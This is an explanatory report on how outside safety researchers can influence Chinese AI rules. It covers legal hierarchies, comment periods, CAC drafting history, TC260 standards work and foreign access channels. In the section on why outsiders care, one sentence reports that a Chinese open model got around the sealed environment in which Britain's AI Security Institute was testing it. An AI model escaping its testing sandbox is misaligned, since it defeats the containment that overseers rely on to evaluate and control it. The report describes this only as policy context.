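# How safety researchers can influence AI regulation in other countries: channels, timing and limits

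## Rules, standards and the people who may comment on them

Several governments are writing binding rules for advanced artificial intelligence. People and organizations in other countries sometimes try to influence these rules, though they have no vote or official standing in the country making them. They comment on published drafts, join technical committees, do research that local experts use, or pay for such work.

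A researcher in London studies how AI systems might escape human control, and a standards committee in Beijing is drafting requirements on the same problem for models that people in London will also download and run. The researcher cannot vote in China, knows nobody on the committee and may not read Chinese. Whether the researcher's writing can change a clause depends a good deal on what kind of text the committee is drafting and how far along the draft is.

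The safety content of a rule means its provisions on severe harms from advanced AI. These harms include help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. The same documents often contain rules on censorship, privacy or consumer protection, but those raise different questions. Chinese authorities are working on safety content now. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that they had approved a project for a mandatory standard on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The European Union is the natural comparison because outside experts held formal drafting roles there.

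### Six kinds of text, from most to least binding

A statute, which the legislature passes, ranks highest, and lower texts may not contradict it. The EU's AI Act has this rank. In November 2026, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China still had no national AI statute, though an official of the state planning agency had just promised faster work on a comprehensive one. *China’s Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) reports that the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, but that the project then gave way to more pressing economic problems.

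The next category is the ministry rule, which an agency issues under powers granted by statute. Most of China's binding law on AI takes this form. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which mainly controls online content, led the rules on recommendation algorithms (2021), synthetic media (2022) and generative AI (2023), all of which allow fines and other penalties. More recently, in April 2026, several ministries finalised trial measures on AI ethics. The draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, requires companies and universities that build AI systems to set up ethics review committees or hire outside ones.

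A technical standard turns a general duty into requirements that an engineer can test. The highest grade in China is the mandatory national standard, marked GB. Under Article 25 of the *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017, AppInChina's English translation), nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails one. Offenders face civil liability, an entry in their credit record and in some cases prosecution. The law reserves this grade for matters such as human life and health, the safety of property and national security, which cover most of what safety researchers worry about. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that the industry ministry announced a mandatory standard for autonomous driving in August 2026. A mandatory standard formally ranks below a ministry rule, but it can have a stronger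 effect because a product that fails it can't be sold.

The state encourages firms to adopt recommended national standards, marked GB/T, but does not punish those that don't. Technical committees write these standards, and TC260 handles cybersecurity and most AI safety work. *TC260 National AI Standards* (2026), from the compliance vendor Tech Jacks Solutions, lists four standards on generative AI that took effect in 2025. Three are recommended, and only one, on labelling AI-generated content, is mandatory.

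A code of practice explains in detail how a company can meet a duty that a law states in general terms. The EU's code for general-purpose AI models is the leading example. A company may decline to sign it, but must then show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

Voluntary frameworks, which list risks and suggest measures but bind nobody, are at the bottom of the hierarchy. China's AI Safety Governance Framework first appeared in September 2024, under the CAC's guidance, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported the release of version 3.0 two years later. Company pledges are at the same level. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reported that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were among twenty organisations that launched a "self-discipline" convention on AI agents in November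 2026. Some developers also publish frontier safety policies, in which they commit to testing their most capable models for dangerous abilities and taking set precautions if they find them.

### How a voluntary text comes to bind

Voluntary texts matter even though they lack the legal force of a mandatory standard, because they can become binding in several ways.

The tidiest way to give a standard legal effect is for a law to refer to it. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law, and few will want the harder task of proving compliance another way. A regulator can get much the same result by testing products against a document that began as advice. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes an example in *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026). In November 2025 the CAC proposed a cybersecurity label for internet-connected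 products, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026 TC260's secretariat issued a draft practice guide for those cameras, and the tests are based on that guide. Within months the committee had received a proposal for a national standard based on the guide.

Companies can also bind themselves to recommended standards. Chinese law requires a firm to announce which standards it follows, including recommended ones, and makes it liable if its products don't meet them.

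The least direct route is the spread of ideas. Carnegie Endowment (2026) traced one example, on chatbots that imitate people. Chinese policy circles had often discussed the court case involving Character.ai, an American chatbot company. In September 2025, these discussions led a Chinese standards body to add emotional dependence on humanlike AI to version 2.0 of the voluntary framework. Regulators then drafted binding rules that addressed the same concern.

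Qiao-Franco and van Beek class TC260's standards as non-binding guidance, which is legally correct. But they also describe standards as a way for Chinese officials to experiment with regulation, and a requirement that has survived a trial in a recommended standard is an obvious candidate for a stricter text. TC260 hints at this in its draft ethical security guidelines for AI applications, which were voluntary but, according to LexisNexis' *TC260 Seeks Comments on Ethical Security Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Applications 1.0* (2026), may also "serve as a reference for competent authorities".

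### The stages of rule-making

Most rules pass through seven stages, in China as elsewhere, though drafts can slip backwards or skip a step.

1. Agenda: officials decide that a problem needs a rule, and which agency will write it.
2. Drafting: a small group of officials and experts settles the scope, the definitions and the main duties.
3. Consultation within government: other ministries ask for changes before they agree to sign.
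4. Comment draft: the agency publishes the text and takes written opinions until a deadline.
5. Adoption: the agency or legislature issues the final version.
6. Implementing standards: technical committees work out what the duties mean in practice and how to test for them.
7. Review: the authorities revise the text, replace it or repeal it.

The comment draft is the stage that outsiders notice, because they are invited to respond to it. It comes late, after the drafters have settled the structure and other ministries have bargained over the wording. By then, the drafters may no longer be able to change some points, while others may stay open well past the comment deadline.

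Draft rules sometimes change after public comment. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives dates that put about four months between the draft and final text of the rule on recommendation algorithms, and ten months for the rule on synthetic media. The generative AI rule took three months, from April to July 2023, and the final version was much less restrictive. The draft had required training data and chatbot answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee, and Chinese scholars and companies debated it in public. The people pressing for change were domestic, and many had a business to protect, so a foreign safety researcher who wants a stricter clause starts from a weaker position.

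Comment periods can be so short that someone who waits for an English translation will often miss the deadline. TC260 published the ethical guidelines on 17 April 2026 and closed the consultation nine days later, on 26 April. The guidelines were relevant to safety researchers because one of the five risks they covered was the weakening of human control, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). That November, China's data agency allowed ten days for comments on a draft on the use of data in AI. It took comments by email and asked for the sender's name, organisation and contact details, according to Kangxin's *国家データ局、AI向けデータ利用のルール整備へ意見募集* (2026).

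Statutes move more slowly because a Chinese bill normally goes through three readings, though the legislature can pass one sooner, according to Business Standard. The Standardization Law had its readings in April, August and October 2017, and NPC Observer's *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* lists a round of public comment at each of the first two. Anyone who misses the chance to influence a standard gets another when it is reviewed, which Chinese law generally requires within five years. The AI safety framework has been updated more often, with a new version every September since 2024.

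### Direct and indirect influence

Influence is direct when the outsider's own words reach the drafters, through a written comment, a meeting or a seat on the committee. The revision of China's Standardization Law is an unusually well-dated example. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates standards in the United States, followed the revision throughout and wrote in *China's National People's Congress Officially Promulgates Standardization Law* (2017) that it had "actively engaged the Chinese government". PHCPPros' *China Officially Promulgates Standardization Law* lists ANSI's comments under March 2016, May 2017 and September 2017. The last two dates fall just after the first and second readings, when a comment had the best chance of being useful. These dates show that ANSI had access and timed its comments well, but it is much harder to establish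 whether any clause changed as a result.

A committee seat gives more influence, since members see drafts earlier and can argue back, but it is one seat among many. When TC260's working group on AI safety met in Shanghai in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed standards, more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

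Indirect influence works through domestic experts who read a foreign paper or follow a foreign law, find something useful and put it to officials as their own proposal. Sheehan places this in the "world of ideas", where scholars, companies and journalists argue over a problem before ministries write anything binding. Intermediaries, the people or organisations with standing inside the country who carry ideas across, have had considerable freedom on technical subjects. A group of Chinese scholars who published a model AI law in 2024 took its tiered classification of AI systems partly from the EU's AI Act. Their draft has no official force, and nobody can say how much of it a future statute will keep.

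Qiao-Franco and van Beek suggest that contact between Chinese experts and their foreign peers helps explain why Chinese and international rules have converged. That is plausible, but similar rules are weak evidence of contact, because people facing the same technology can independently develop the same concerns. The model law is better evidence because the borrowing can be tied to particular provisions.

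Intermediaries also have their own purposes. While Chinese officials were considering rules on deepfakes, the technology company Tencent promoted the blander term "deep synthesis", which ended up in the title of the 2022 regulation. Intermediaries can reword a foreign researcher's idea in the same way. The researcher gains reach but loses control over the wording, and may never learn what happened to the idea.

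### Why outsiders care, and whose rules they are

Another country's AI rules matter in practice because its AI is also used abroad. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀* (2026), citing a study by MIT and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, reported that Chinese open models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify, took 17.1 per cent of worldwide downloads over a year, against 15.8 per cent for American ones. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that in August 2026 one of these models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the sealed environment in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. China is also worried about foreign models. Its state security minister wrote in September that advanced models from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI could endanger the country's critical infrastructure.

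How much a national rule protects people in other countries depends on what it regulates. Sheehan predicted in 2023 that Chinese requirements would spread abroad as the default settings of exported technology. This is only partly true of open models, because users elsewhere can remove the defaults. A requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it could help people everywhere, while a requirement on companies that run chatbots inside China would do much less for anyone outside the country.

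Foreign firms that sell in China must meet its mandatory standards, and its export rules can affect research partners abroad. China has proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, with automatic licences for some joint research, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. China's market regulator also says the country has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Global Times' *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI*.

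One objection to foreign involvement is that rules belong to the people who live under them. A foreign researcher pays none of the costs of compliance, answers to nobody in the country and can walk away if the rule turns out badly. The Chinese government holds a version of this view as policy. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative includes respect for each country's sovereignty and laws among its principles, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek link Chinese diplomacy on AI to a long-standing concern that Western powers dominate the rules for technology. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, voiced a similar fear in 2023 when he warned against letting China "write the rules of the road" for AI. An American who would object to Chinese experts shaping a bill in Congress has to explain why it is acceptable for American experts to shape Chinese law.

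One answer is that people whom a decision could seriously harm have some claim to a hearing, wherever they live. Chinese officials come close to accepting the premise. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said that "no single country or enterprise" could develop effective solutions on its own. But he was talking about cooperation between states, with the United Nations in the main role, so private researchers can't take his remark as an invitation. The argument from shared harm also covers less than its users sometimes assume. It is strong for loss of control and for weapons, where a failure in one country can injure people in another, but it gives foreigners little say over how China labels advertisements or protects consumers.

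Another answer is that officials are free to ignore comments. Some would add that Chinese citizens do not choose their rule-makers in competitive elections either. That may weaken the government's claim to speak for them, but it gives foreigners no authority in its place. The point about comments is sounder, as long as officials know who is behind them. Officials can discount a signed letter from a foreign institute as they see fit, but they can't do the same with a local expert's report if they don't know that a foreign funder commissioned it.

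## How a Chinese AI rule is drafted

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) relies on academics, think tanks and companies to help write its AI rules, because its officials know much less about machine learning than about controlling online content. When they met ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, to discuss its algorithms, the company's representatives had to use metaphors and simplified language. Many of the people who help the agency follow foreign research and law.

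Much of what outsiders know about this process comes from one researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) works backwards from the finished rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media to find where their main provisions came from. It draws on state media, public documents and conversations with people who had advised the drafters.

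### Four layers

Sheehan's model has four layers: real-world events, Xi Jinping's priorities and Communist Party ideology, debate among experts and companies, and the bureaucracy.

An event creates the need for a rule. ChatGPT prompted the generative AI measures of 2023, and Toutiao prompted the recommendation-algorithm rule. Toutiao, a ByteDance app, had become the most popular source of news on Chinese phones by 2016. In December of that year, its founder told a business magazine that the app needed no editor-in-chief and would not impose any values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published a rebuttal that month, and in September 2017 its website published attacks on recommendation algorithms on three consecutive days. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

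Party ideology explains why the popular news app Toutiao counted as a problem. The party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a news story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. Xi also sets broad priorities. In 2018 he said China must ensure AI is safe, reliable and controllable, and he left officials to work out what that meant. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had managed the early AI rules himself. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other fields but did not do so for these rules, and the texts lack the uncompromising style of policies he has taken over personally. This conclusion is inferred from a lack of evidence and covers only the first few rules.

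An official question-and-answer sheet on the 2023 measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, lists Xi's instructions first among the reasons for issuing them. It quotes his remarks about developing general AI, fostering innovation and guarding against risk, made at a 28 April 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body. The meeting took place after the CAC had published its draft and before it issued the final text. This fits Sheehan's account of a leader who sets the general direction, and the remarks may have helped the people who wanted a less strict rule.

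Foreign ideas enter mainly through the expert debate, which Sheehan calls the "world of ideas". The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has worked closely with the CAC on AI. A Tsinghua University institute has written reports on what China could learn from algorithm rules abroad. Nobody in this debate will propose something that contradicts Xi's stated wishes, but Sheehan found the debate unusually open in 2023, perhaps because the questions were technical and new, and few ministries or state companies had an old position to defend. Timing also affected what the experts could borrow. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the EU's AI Act while they worked on the first rules, but the Act moved too slowly, so they had to proceed without it.

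Ministries and party bodies, the last layer, turn proposals into text, but they also influence the priorities set above them. In December 2020 the party's Central Committee issued a five-year outline for legislation that named recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Sheehan credits the CAC, which went on to regulate both, with getting them onto the list.

Sheehan based the model mainly on rules about online content, the CAC's main area of responsibility. A rule on biological weapons or loss of control could start in another ministry, with different experts involved. In 2023, he thought it was unclear whether the CAC would keep its leading role once regulation extended to frontier research.

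### From lead bureau to signature

The CAC starts work on a rule long before it has a draft. Early in 2019 it asked the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include companies, universities and state-owned firms, to set up a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee, which held workshops with the big platforms, wrote a pledge for companies and devised technical requirements for recommendation systems. By 2020 the alliance was certifying products against those requirements. Late in 2019 the CAC also issued two rules that covered deepfakes and lists of trending topics. When these proved too vague, it began work on fuller ones.

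Drafting has seven steps, and outsiders can see only some of them. The table follows the account by Sheehan, who says most of the work happens in private.

| Step | What happens | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lead bureau | One of the CAC's dozen or more bureaus takes charge of the text | Inferred from the bureau that receives public comments |
| 2. Expert consultation | Officials hold informal talks and workshops, commission reports and ask some experts to draft passages | Sheehan's account; some scholars also publicise their role |
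| 3. Circulation inside the CAC | Other bureaus send comments | Sheehan's reconstruction, for the first two rules |
| 4. Circulation to ministries | Other agencies with an interest send comments | The same reconstruction |
| 5. Comment draft | The CAC publishes the text and takes opinions from anyone | Observed: the draft and its deadline are public |
| 6. Second round among ministries | Agencies comment on the revised text | Partly inferred; new signatories and new clauses are consistent with it |
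| 7. Signature | The heads of the CAC and its partner agencies issue the rule | Observed: names and dates are public |

The lead bureau matters because each bureau head has their own network of experts and may trust lawyers more than engineers, or the reverse. The CAC's Bureau of Cyber Rule of Law appears to have drafted the first two rules, and its Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau appears to have drafted the generative AI measures. An outsider who relies on public documents learns which bureau is leading from the address for comments, and by then the bureau's own experts have done most of their work.

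A single rule may involve more than a hundred experts. Some give general advice, while others "take the pen", in Sheehan's phrase, and write part of the text. The CAC sometimes forms an official drafting group, but it does not always publish the members' names. A foreign researcher who knows one of these experts may therefore know someone who wrote a clause or someone who attended a single workshop.

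The State Council's regulation on how ministries make rules (规章制定程序条例), revised in 2017, says that the public comment period should generally be at least 30 days. "Generally" allows exceptions, but the CAC has kept close to 30 days. It published the recommendation-algorithm draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. It published the draft on human-like AI services on 27 December 2025 and set a deadline of 25 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *China outlines rules to regulate human-like AI companion apps* (2025). The minimum applies to ministry rules but not to guidance from standards committees, so TC260 could close its consultation on ethical guidelines after nine days.

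Officials do not have long to use comments after the deadline. A CAC meeting approved the recommendation-algorithm rule on 16 November 2021, about seven weeks after comments closed, according to the order that issued it (reproduced in Chinese in Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, *Translation*). The industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator also consented, on dates not given in the order, and the heads of all four bodies signed on 31 December.

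### Competitors and delivery workers

Two clauses of the recommendation-algorithm rule had little to do with the CAC's worries about online content, and they entered the text by different routes.

The first, Article 15 of the final rule, forbids platforms from using algorithms to obstruct other companies' services or to engage in monopolistic acts or unfair competition. Sheehan attributes it to the market regulator, which signed the final version but not the draft. That agency enforces China's antitrust law and was then leading a campaign against the big platform companies. Graham Webster, who compiled the list of changes in the English translation, drew the same link. Neither cites anyone who saw the bargaining, so the link is an inference, though a good one.

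The clause was also less new than either account suggests. The August draft, in DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), already banned "self-preferencing" and "improper competition" in a long article about fake accounts and manipulated rankings. The final text has a separate article on competition and mentions monopoly for the first time. If the market regulator did ask for this, it was strengthening a ban that the CAC had already put in the draft.

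Article 20 requires platforms that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' rights, including pay and rest. Its history begins in September 2020, when *Renwu*, a magazine under a state-owned publisher, ran a long investigation titled "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System". The magazine described how the two dominant delivery apps, Meituan and Ele.me, cut delivery times until riders ran red lights to keep up. Its reporter drew on Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who had spent years surveying riders. The sociologists cited American academics such as Nick Seaver, who had written about algorithms as a form of culture.

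The article went viral, and state media joined in the criticism. In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve the algorithms that assign orders and set pay. Later that month seven agencies, led by the market regulator and the CAC, told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" and adopt a "moderate" one. The CAC's draft followed in August. Advisers who had worked on the rule told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the outcry were the reason for the worker clause. Their direct testimony makes the clause one of the best-documented cases of a Chinese AI provision that began outside government.

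The August draft already had a worker clause, Article 17, although Sheehan at one point counts the corresponding Article 20 among the additions to the final text. The final version added the specific mention of pay and rest. The topic was therefore in the text by the time the public could comment, and only how specific the duty would be remained open.

The foreign contribution in this case was small. American scholarship helped Chinese sociologists describe a problem they had found in their own fieldwork, but nobody has shown that it influenced the wording of the clause. The government was also selective about domestic criticism, giving more weight to riders' complaints when a magazine published them than when riders protested. Police detained leaders of riders' strikes during the same period and arrested a prominent labour organiser in early 2021.

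Other changes in the final text tightened some rules and loosened others. The CAC raised the maximum fine from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan and added a ban on generating fake news and an article on protecting older users. It dropped a ban on "discriminatory or biased" user tags. It also turned a duty to vary recommendations and make rankings easier to understand into mere encouragement. It is unknown who asked for these changes. The public security ministry, another late signatory, may have wanted the new wording on telecom fraud, but that is a guess.

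### "Deep synthesis" and the algorithm registry

The second CAC rule started as a response to deepfakes. In February 2019 a Chinese internet user swapped one actress's face for another's in a clip from an old television series, and the clip went viral. Two months later a legislative subcommittee proposed a ban on using technology to forge a person's likeness. The discussion drew on foreign work from the start. The first article on deepfakes in Chinese state media, in August 2018, was about an American military research project to detect fake videos. A Beijing newspaper that covered the face-swap scandal cited a video explainer by the Carnegie Endowment.

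Tencent owns streaming services and games as well as the messaging app WeChat, and a harsh rule on deepfakes threatened a business it hoped to build. In May 2020 the company's research institute published a report on AI-generated content. The institute called it "amateur and unscientific" to use the word "deepfake" for all such content and proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term no Chinese state media article had used before. It surveyed American and European bills and conceded that some regulation might be necessary, but warned governments not to rush.

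Sheehan could not establish how the term "deep synthesis" reached the title of the CAC's draft. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or the drafters may have picked up a phrase already in circulation. Either way, the change may have hurt Tencent. The party had asked for a rule on deepfakes, but Tencent's report covered every kind of synthetic media to show how useful the technology could be. The CAC adopted this broad definition along with the name, so the rule also covered generated text and image editing, though the CAC may have been planning a wide scope anyway.

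The evidence for a foreign source is stronger for the algorithm registry, a government database created by the recommendation-algorithm rule. Companies whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people must file an entry within ten working days of launching a service. While the CAC was consulting on the rule, one expert pointed to a directory that New York City had just created, in which the city's agencies disclosed the algorithms they used. The public entries in the two systems are similar, describing in simple terms what an algorithm is for and how it works, and sometimes which data its developers used.

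This is better evidence than a resemblance alone, because someone presented the American example to the CAC while the rule could still change. Sheehan still treats New York's influence only as a possibility, and the idea may have come from within China. Liu Deliang, a Chinese legal scholar, called for an algorithm registry in 2016, after the death of a student who had received bogus treatment he found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Chinese agencies also register many things routinely, and the CAC had set up a registry for blockchain services in 2019, so it may have needed no prompting.

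If the idea did come from New York, Chinese regulators changed it. New York's directory shows citizens how their government uses algorithms, whereas China's registry covers companies. The CAC also collects information it does not publish, including lists of training datasets. In 2023 regulators began withholding registration from generative AI models until they were satisfied that the models were safe, which made the filing system work much like a licensing system. A draft standard from October 2023 set out tests that a model would have to pass before registration, most of them about forbidden content. The registry remains in use, and the 2026 rules on human-like AI services also require providers to file.

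### What changed between draft and final text

The CAC issued all four of its main AI drafts alone, and other agencies joined it each time for the final version.

| Rule | Draft | Final | Issuing agencies, draft and final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1, then 4 |
| Deep synthesis | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 1, then 3 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 1, then 7 |
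| Human-like AI services | 27 December 2025 | 10 April 2026 | 1, then 5 |

Each new agency can ask for something in return for its signature, so the second round among ministries is a likely source of late changes. Foreigners also have the least chance of following this round.

The changes to the deep synthesis rule that Sheehan considers most notable, to its title and scope, came before the comment draft. The January 2022 text, which Creemers (2022) put into English in *Translation*, already had the new name, labelling duties and content controls. The industry and public security ministries joined as signatories of the final version.

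The generative AI measures changed much more after the draft was published. The draft demanded "true and accurate" training data. Article 7 of the final measures instead requires providers to take effective steps to improve the quality of the data and make it more truthful and accurate, which a company can do. New articles encourage innovation and international exchange. The agencies also deleted the fines, as the accounting firm PwC (2023) noted in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地*. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators are to start with guidance and correction, and can suspend a service if the company refuses or the breach is serious.

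*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*, by the law firm Han Kun (2023), shows that the scope also changed between the draft and the final text. The draft applied to people who "develop or use" generative AI products to serve the public in China. The final text refers only to using the technology to provide such services. It also explicitly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

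PwC wrote that the final text fully absorbed feedback from all sides, but did not say whose. Han Kun's lawyers, for example, had published suggestions in April. Even if a change matches one of their suggestions, the drafters may have been responding to others who made the same complaint.

The rules on human-like AI services, such as chatbot companions, show a more mixed pattern. The draft covered products that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users. The final text covers only "continuous" emotional interaction and exempts customer service, study aids and work assistants. Most of the changes made compliance easier, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. The draft required a person to take over the conversation when a user was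 in grave danger, such as from suicidal thoughts. The final version calls for "necessary intervention measures" and requires the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. The agencies also dropped a ban on virtual relatives for elderly users.

The final rules were stricter about children than the draft. They forbid virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, and require a parent's consent before under-14s can use other human-like services. Penalties also grew, from mainly warnings and orders to correct a fault in the draft to fines, suspension of services and limits on new user registrations in the final rules (Geopolitechs, *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services*, 2026). The rules took effect on 15 July 2026 (Chen, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*, 2026).

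Nobody has published a record of who asked for these changes either, though the public comments offer a few clues. Early in January, while the consultation was open, the lawyers Jia and Long (2026) wrote in *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* that "emotional interaction" might need a clearer definition, and the final text included one. The foreign analysts Singer and Sheehan (2026) warned in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* that the draft could place heavy new burdens on companies. They published on 26 February, a month after comments had closed and six weeks before the final version, which lightened the burden. An official could in principle have read their article in time, but Chinese companies had good reason to make the same point sooner.

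Final texts can be stricter than drafts. The draft measures on AI ethics review, led by the industry ministry, required institutions to set up ethics committees only "where conditions permit". The final version of April 2026 removed that phrase. It also barred an outside review centre from doing both the first review and the expert re-examination of the same high-risk project.

None of the documented changes to the four CAC rules added or removed safety content. The "human takeover" in the companion draft was meant to help a person in distress, not to guard against loss of control over an AI system.

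Under an exemption in the generative AI measures, a developer may build and test a powerful model for its own use without being covered, provided that it does not offer the model to the public. The exemption hardly matters for ordinary chatbot harms, but it matters a good deal for loss of control, because a system can escape its developer's supervision before any customer has used it. The official explanation presents the exemption as a matter of scope and does not discuss that danger. Closing the gap would require a new rule or a revision, and a researcher who proposed one would probably be arguing against the companies and institutes that benefit from the exemption.

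A clause on dangerous capabilities might be harder to get into a CAC rule than the clauses on workers and competition were, because there might be no public anger about the issue and no market regulator to sponsor the clause. Several provisions on dangerous capabilities have instead appeared in standards and voluntary frameworks, which have different drafters.

### Scholars' drafts of an AI law

Chinese legal scholars have also drafted entire AI laws in the hope that the legislature will use them. These drafts put ideas into legal form before a ministry or the legislature has settled on its own text.

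A research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released its Model Law 1.0 in August 2023. Concordia AI organised the English version, DigiChina's *Translation*, so foreign researchers could read and discuss the text while the group was still working on the subject. A group from the China University of Political Science and Law published another draft. Zhang Linghan, a scholar at that university, is among the few people Sheehan names as notable voices in China's AI debates.

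The third draft came from Nanjing University in April 2026. According to AI Safety in China, it is 13 pages long, compared with about 30 for each of the others, because it was meant to be a short "basic law" of principles. A year earlier, its lead author, Chen Kun, had argued for four separate statutes: the basic law and one each on risk, innovation and the use of AI by public bodies. The Nanjing draft prohibits some uses outright, such as large-scale unlawful surveillance and the manipulation of minors. Its high-risk category includes systems capable of automated decision-making or "cross-border diffusion" on a scale that could cause systemic risk. "Cross-border diffusion" might cover a model that copies itself to servers abroad, or it might mean only content that spreads across borders, so an outside expert could help by suggesting clearer wording.

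Two articles in state media that same April argued against a single AI statute for now, one because conditions were "not ripe" and the other because a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. Even if the legislature adopted something like the Nanjing text, it would settle only the principles. Its drafters deliberately left the details to departmental rules, so the CAC and the other ministries would still have to define systemic risk.

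## Channels through which foreigners can reach Chinese rule-makers

A foreigner can email the CAC about a draft, ask a company with a seat on TC260 to raise a point, write a report with a Chinese institute or, if famous enough, meet a member of the Politburo. These channels give access, meaning that someone who writes Chinese rules, or advises those who do, may hear the argument. To have influence, the argument must also change a clause. Access is fairly easy to document because the people involved often announce it, but evidence of influence is scarce, and most of it concerns voluntary texts.

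### Written comments and business groups

Anyone may comment on a draft rule. A foreigner needs a few days to read the draft and write a comment in Chinese. The comment is more likely to fix a vague definition than to add a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, which other ministries would have to agree to.

The CAC does not publish the comments it receives on AI drafts, so there would be no public record of a foreign comment that changed a rule. The foreign example with the clearest dates is still ANSI's work on the Standardization Law, which shows that ANSI had access to Chinese rule-makers but not that it influenced them.

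Foreign companies often comment through a chamber of commerce or trade association. The group collects its members' objections and submits them under its own name, so no single firm has to criticise its own regulator. Some Chinese associations do similar work. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, whose members include foreign firms, regularly sends officials reports on the industry's needs and its concerns about regulations.

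Pressure from foreign business has won better access to standards drafting. CircleID's *China Taking Steps to Show it is Responsive to Foreign Concerns* (2016) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that China had let Microsoft, Intel, Cisco and IBM help draft cybersecurity standards, after previously allowing foreign companies only to observe. The Journal described this as an effort to ease foreign worries about Chinese controls. USITO, an association of American technology companies, reports in *TC260 New Committee Opened To Foreign Participation* that four foreign companies became full members of TC260 for the first time when the committee grew from 48 to 81 members. In 2017 the State Council told agencies to let foreign-funded and domestic companies take part fairly in standards work. A Chinese presentation from that year, *Foreign-funded Enterprises Participate in The Work of China Standardization*,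 promises foreign-funded companies equal rights in drafting and revision.

None of this shows that the companies changed a standard. They are also awkward allies for safety researchers, because they usually want lighter rules. A company and a researcher may still share an interest when a proposed Chinese test matches one the company already runs under its frontier safety policy, since one test for both markets is cheaper than two.

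### Seats on the standards committee

TC260's AI security group, WG9, is new. None of the seven groups that met in December 2024 dealt only with AI. SESEC reports that WG9 has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese units of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute.

Under China's general rules for technical committees, a member must work for an organisation legally established in China. So a British university or a Washington think tank with no legal entity there can't take a seat. A researcher at a company with a Chinese subsidiary can ask colleagues there to make the case, but they may hesitate to ask for a duty their own employer would have to meet.

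Foreign-invested firms hold a small and shrinking share of the seats across all of China's technical committees. SESEC gives official counts of 3,517 members from such firms at the end of 2023 (6.0 per cent of the total) and 3,333 in June 2025 (5.4 per cent). They are spread thinly across 58 per cent of committees.

A seat mainly lets members see a standard before the public does. TC260 held a plenary session and nine working group meetings in Zhuhai from 31 March to 3 April 2026, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). WG9 discussed eight new proposals and five standards already under development. According to the agenda published by SESEC (2026), a basic security specification for AI agents was still a proposal, while a method for grading the security of AI applications had reached the comment stage. Members could still ask what the agent specification should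 cover, but the scope of the grading method was largely settled.

SESEC's staff attended the plenary and sessions of four working groups, including WG9, even though SESEC is not a company with a product to sell. SESEC (2024) names its funders as the European Commission, the secretariat of the European Free Trade Association and Europe's three official standards organisations. It openly aims to promote European and international standards in China and to gather information, so its hosts know its aims when they admit it. A private institute would struggle to get the same invitation, but it can read SESEC's English-language reports and offer SESEC technical material.

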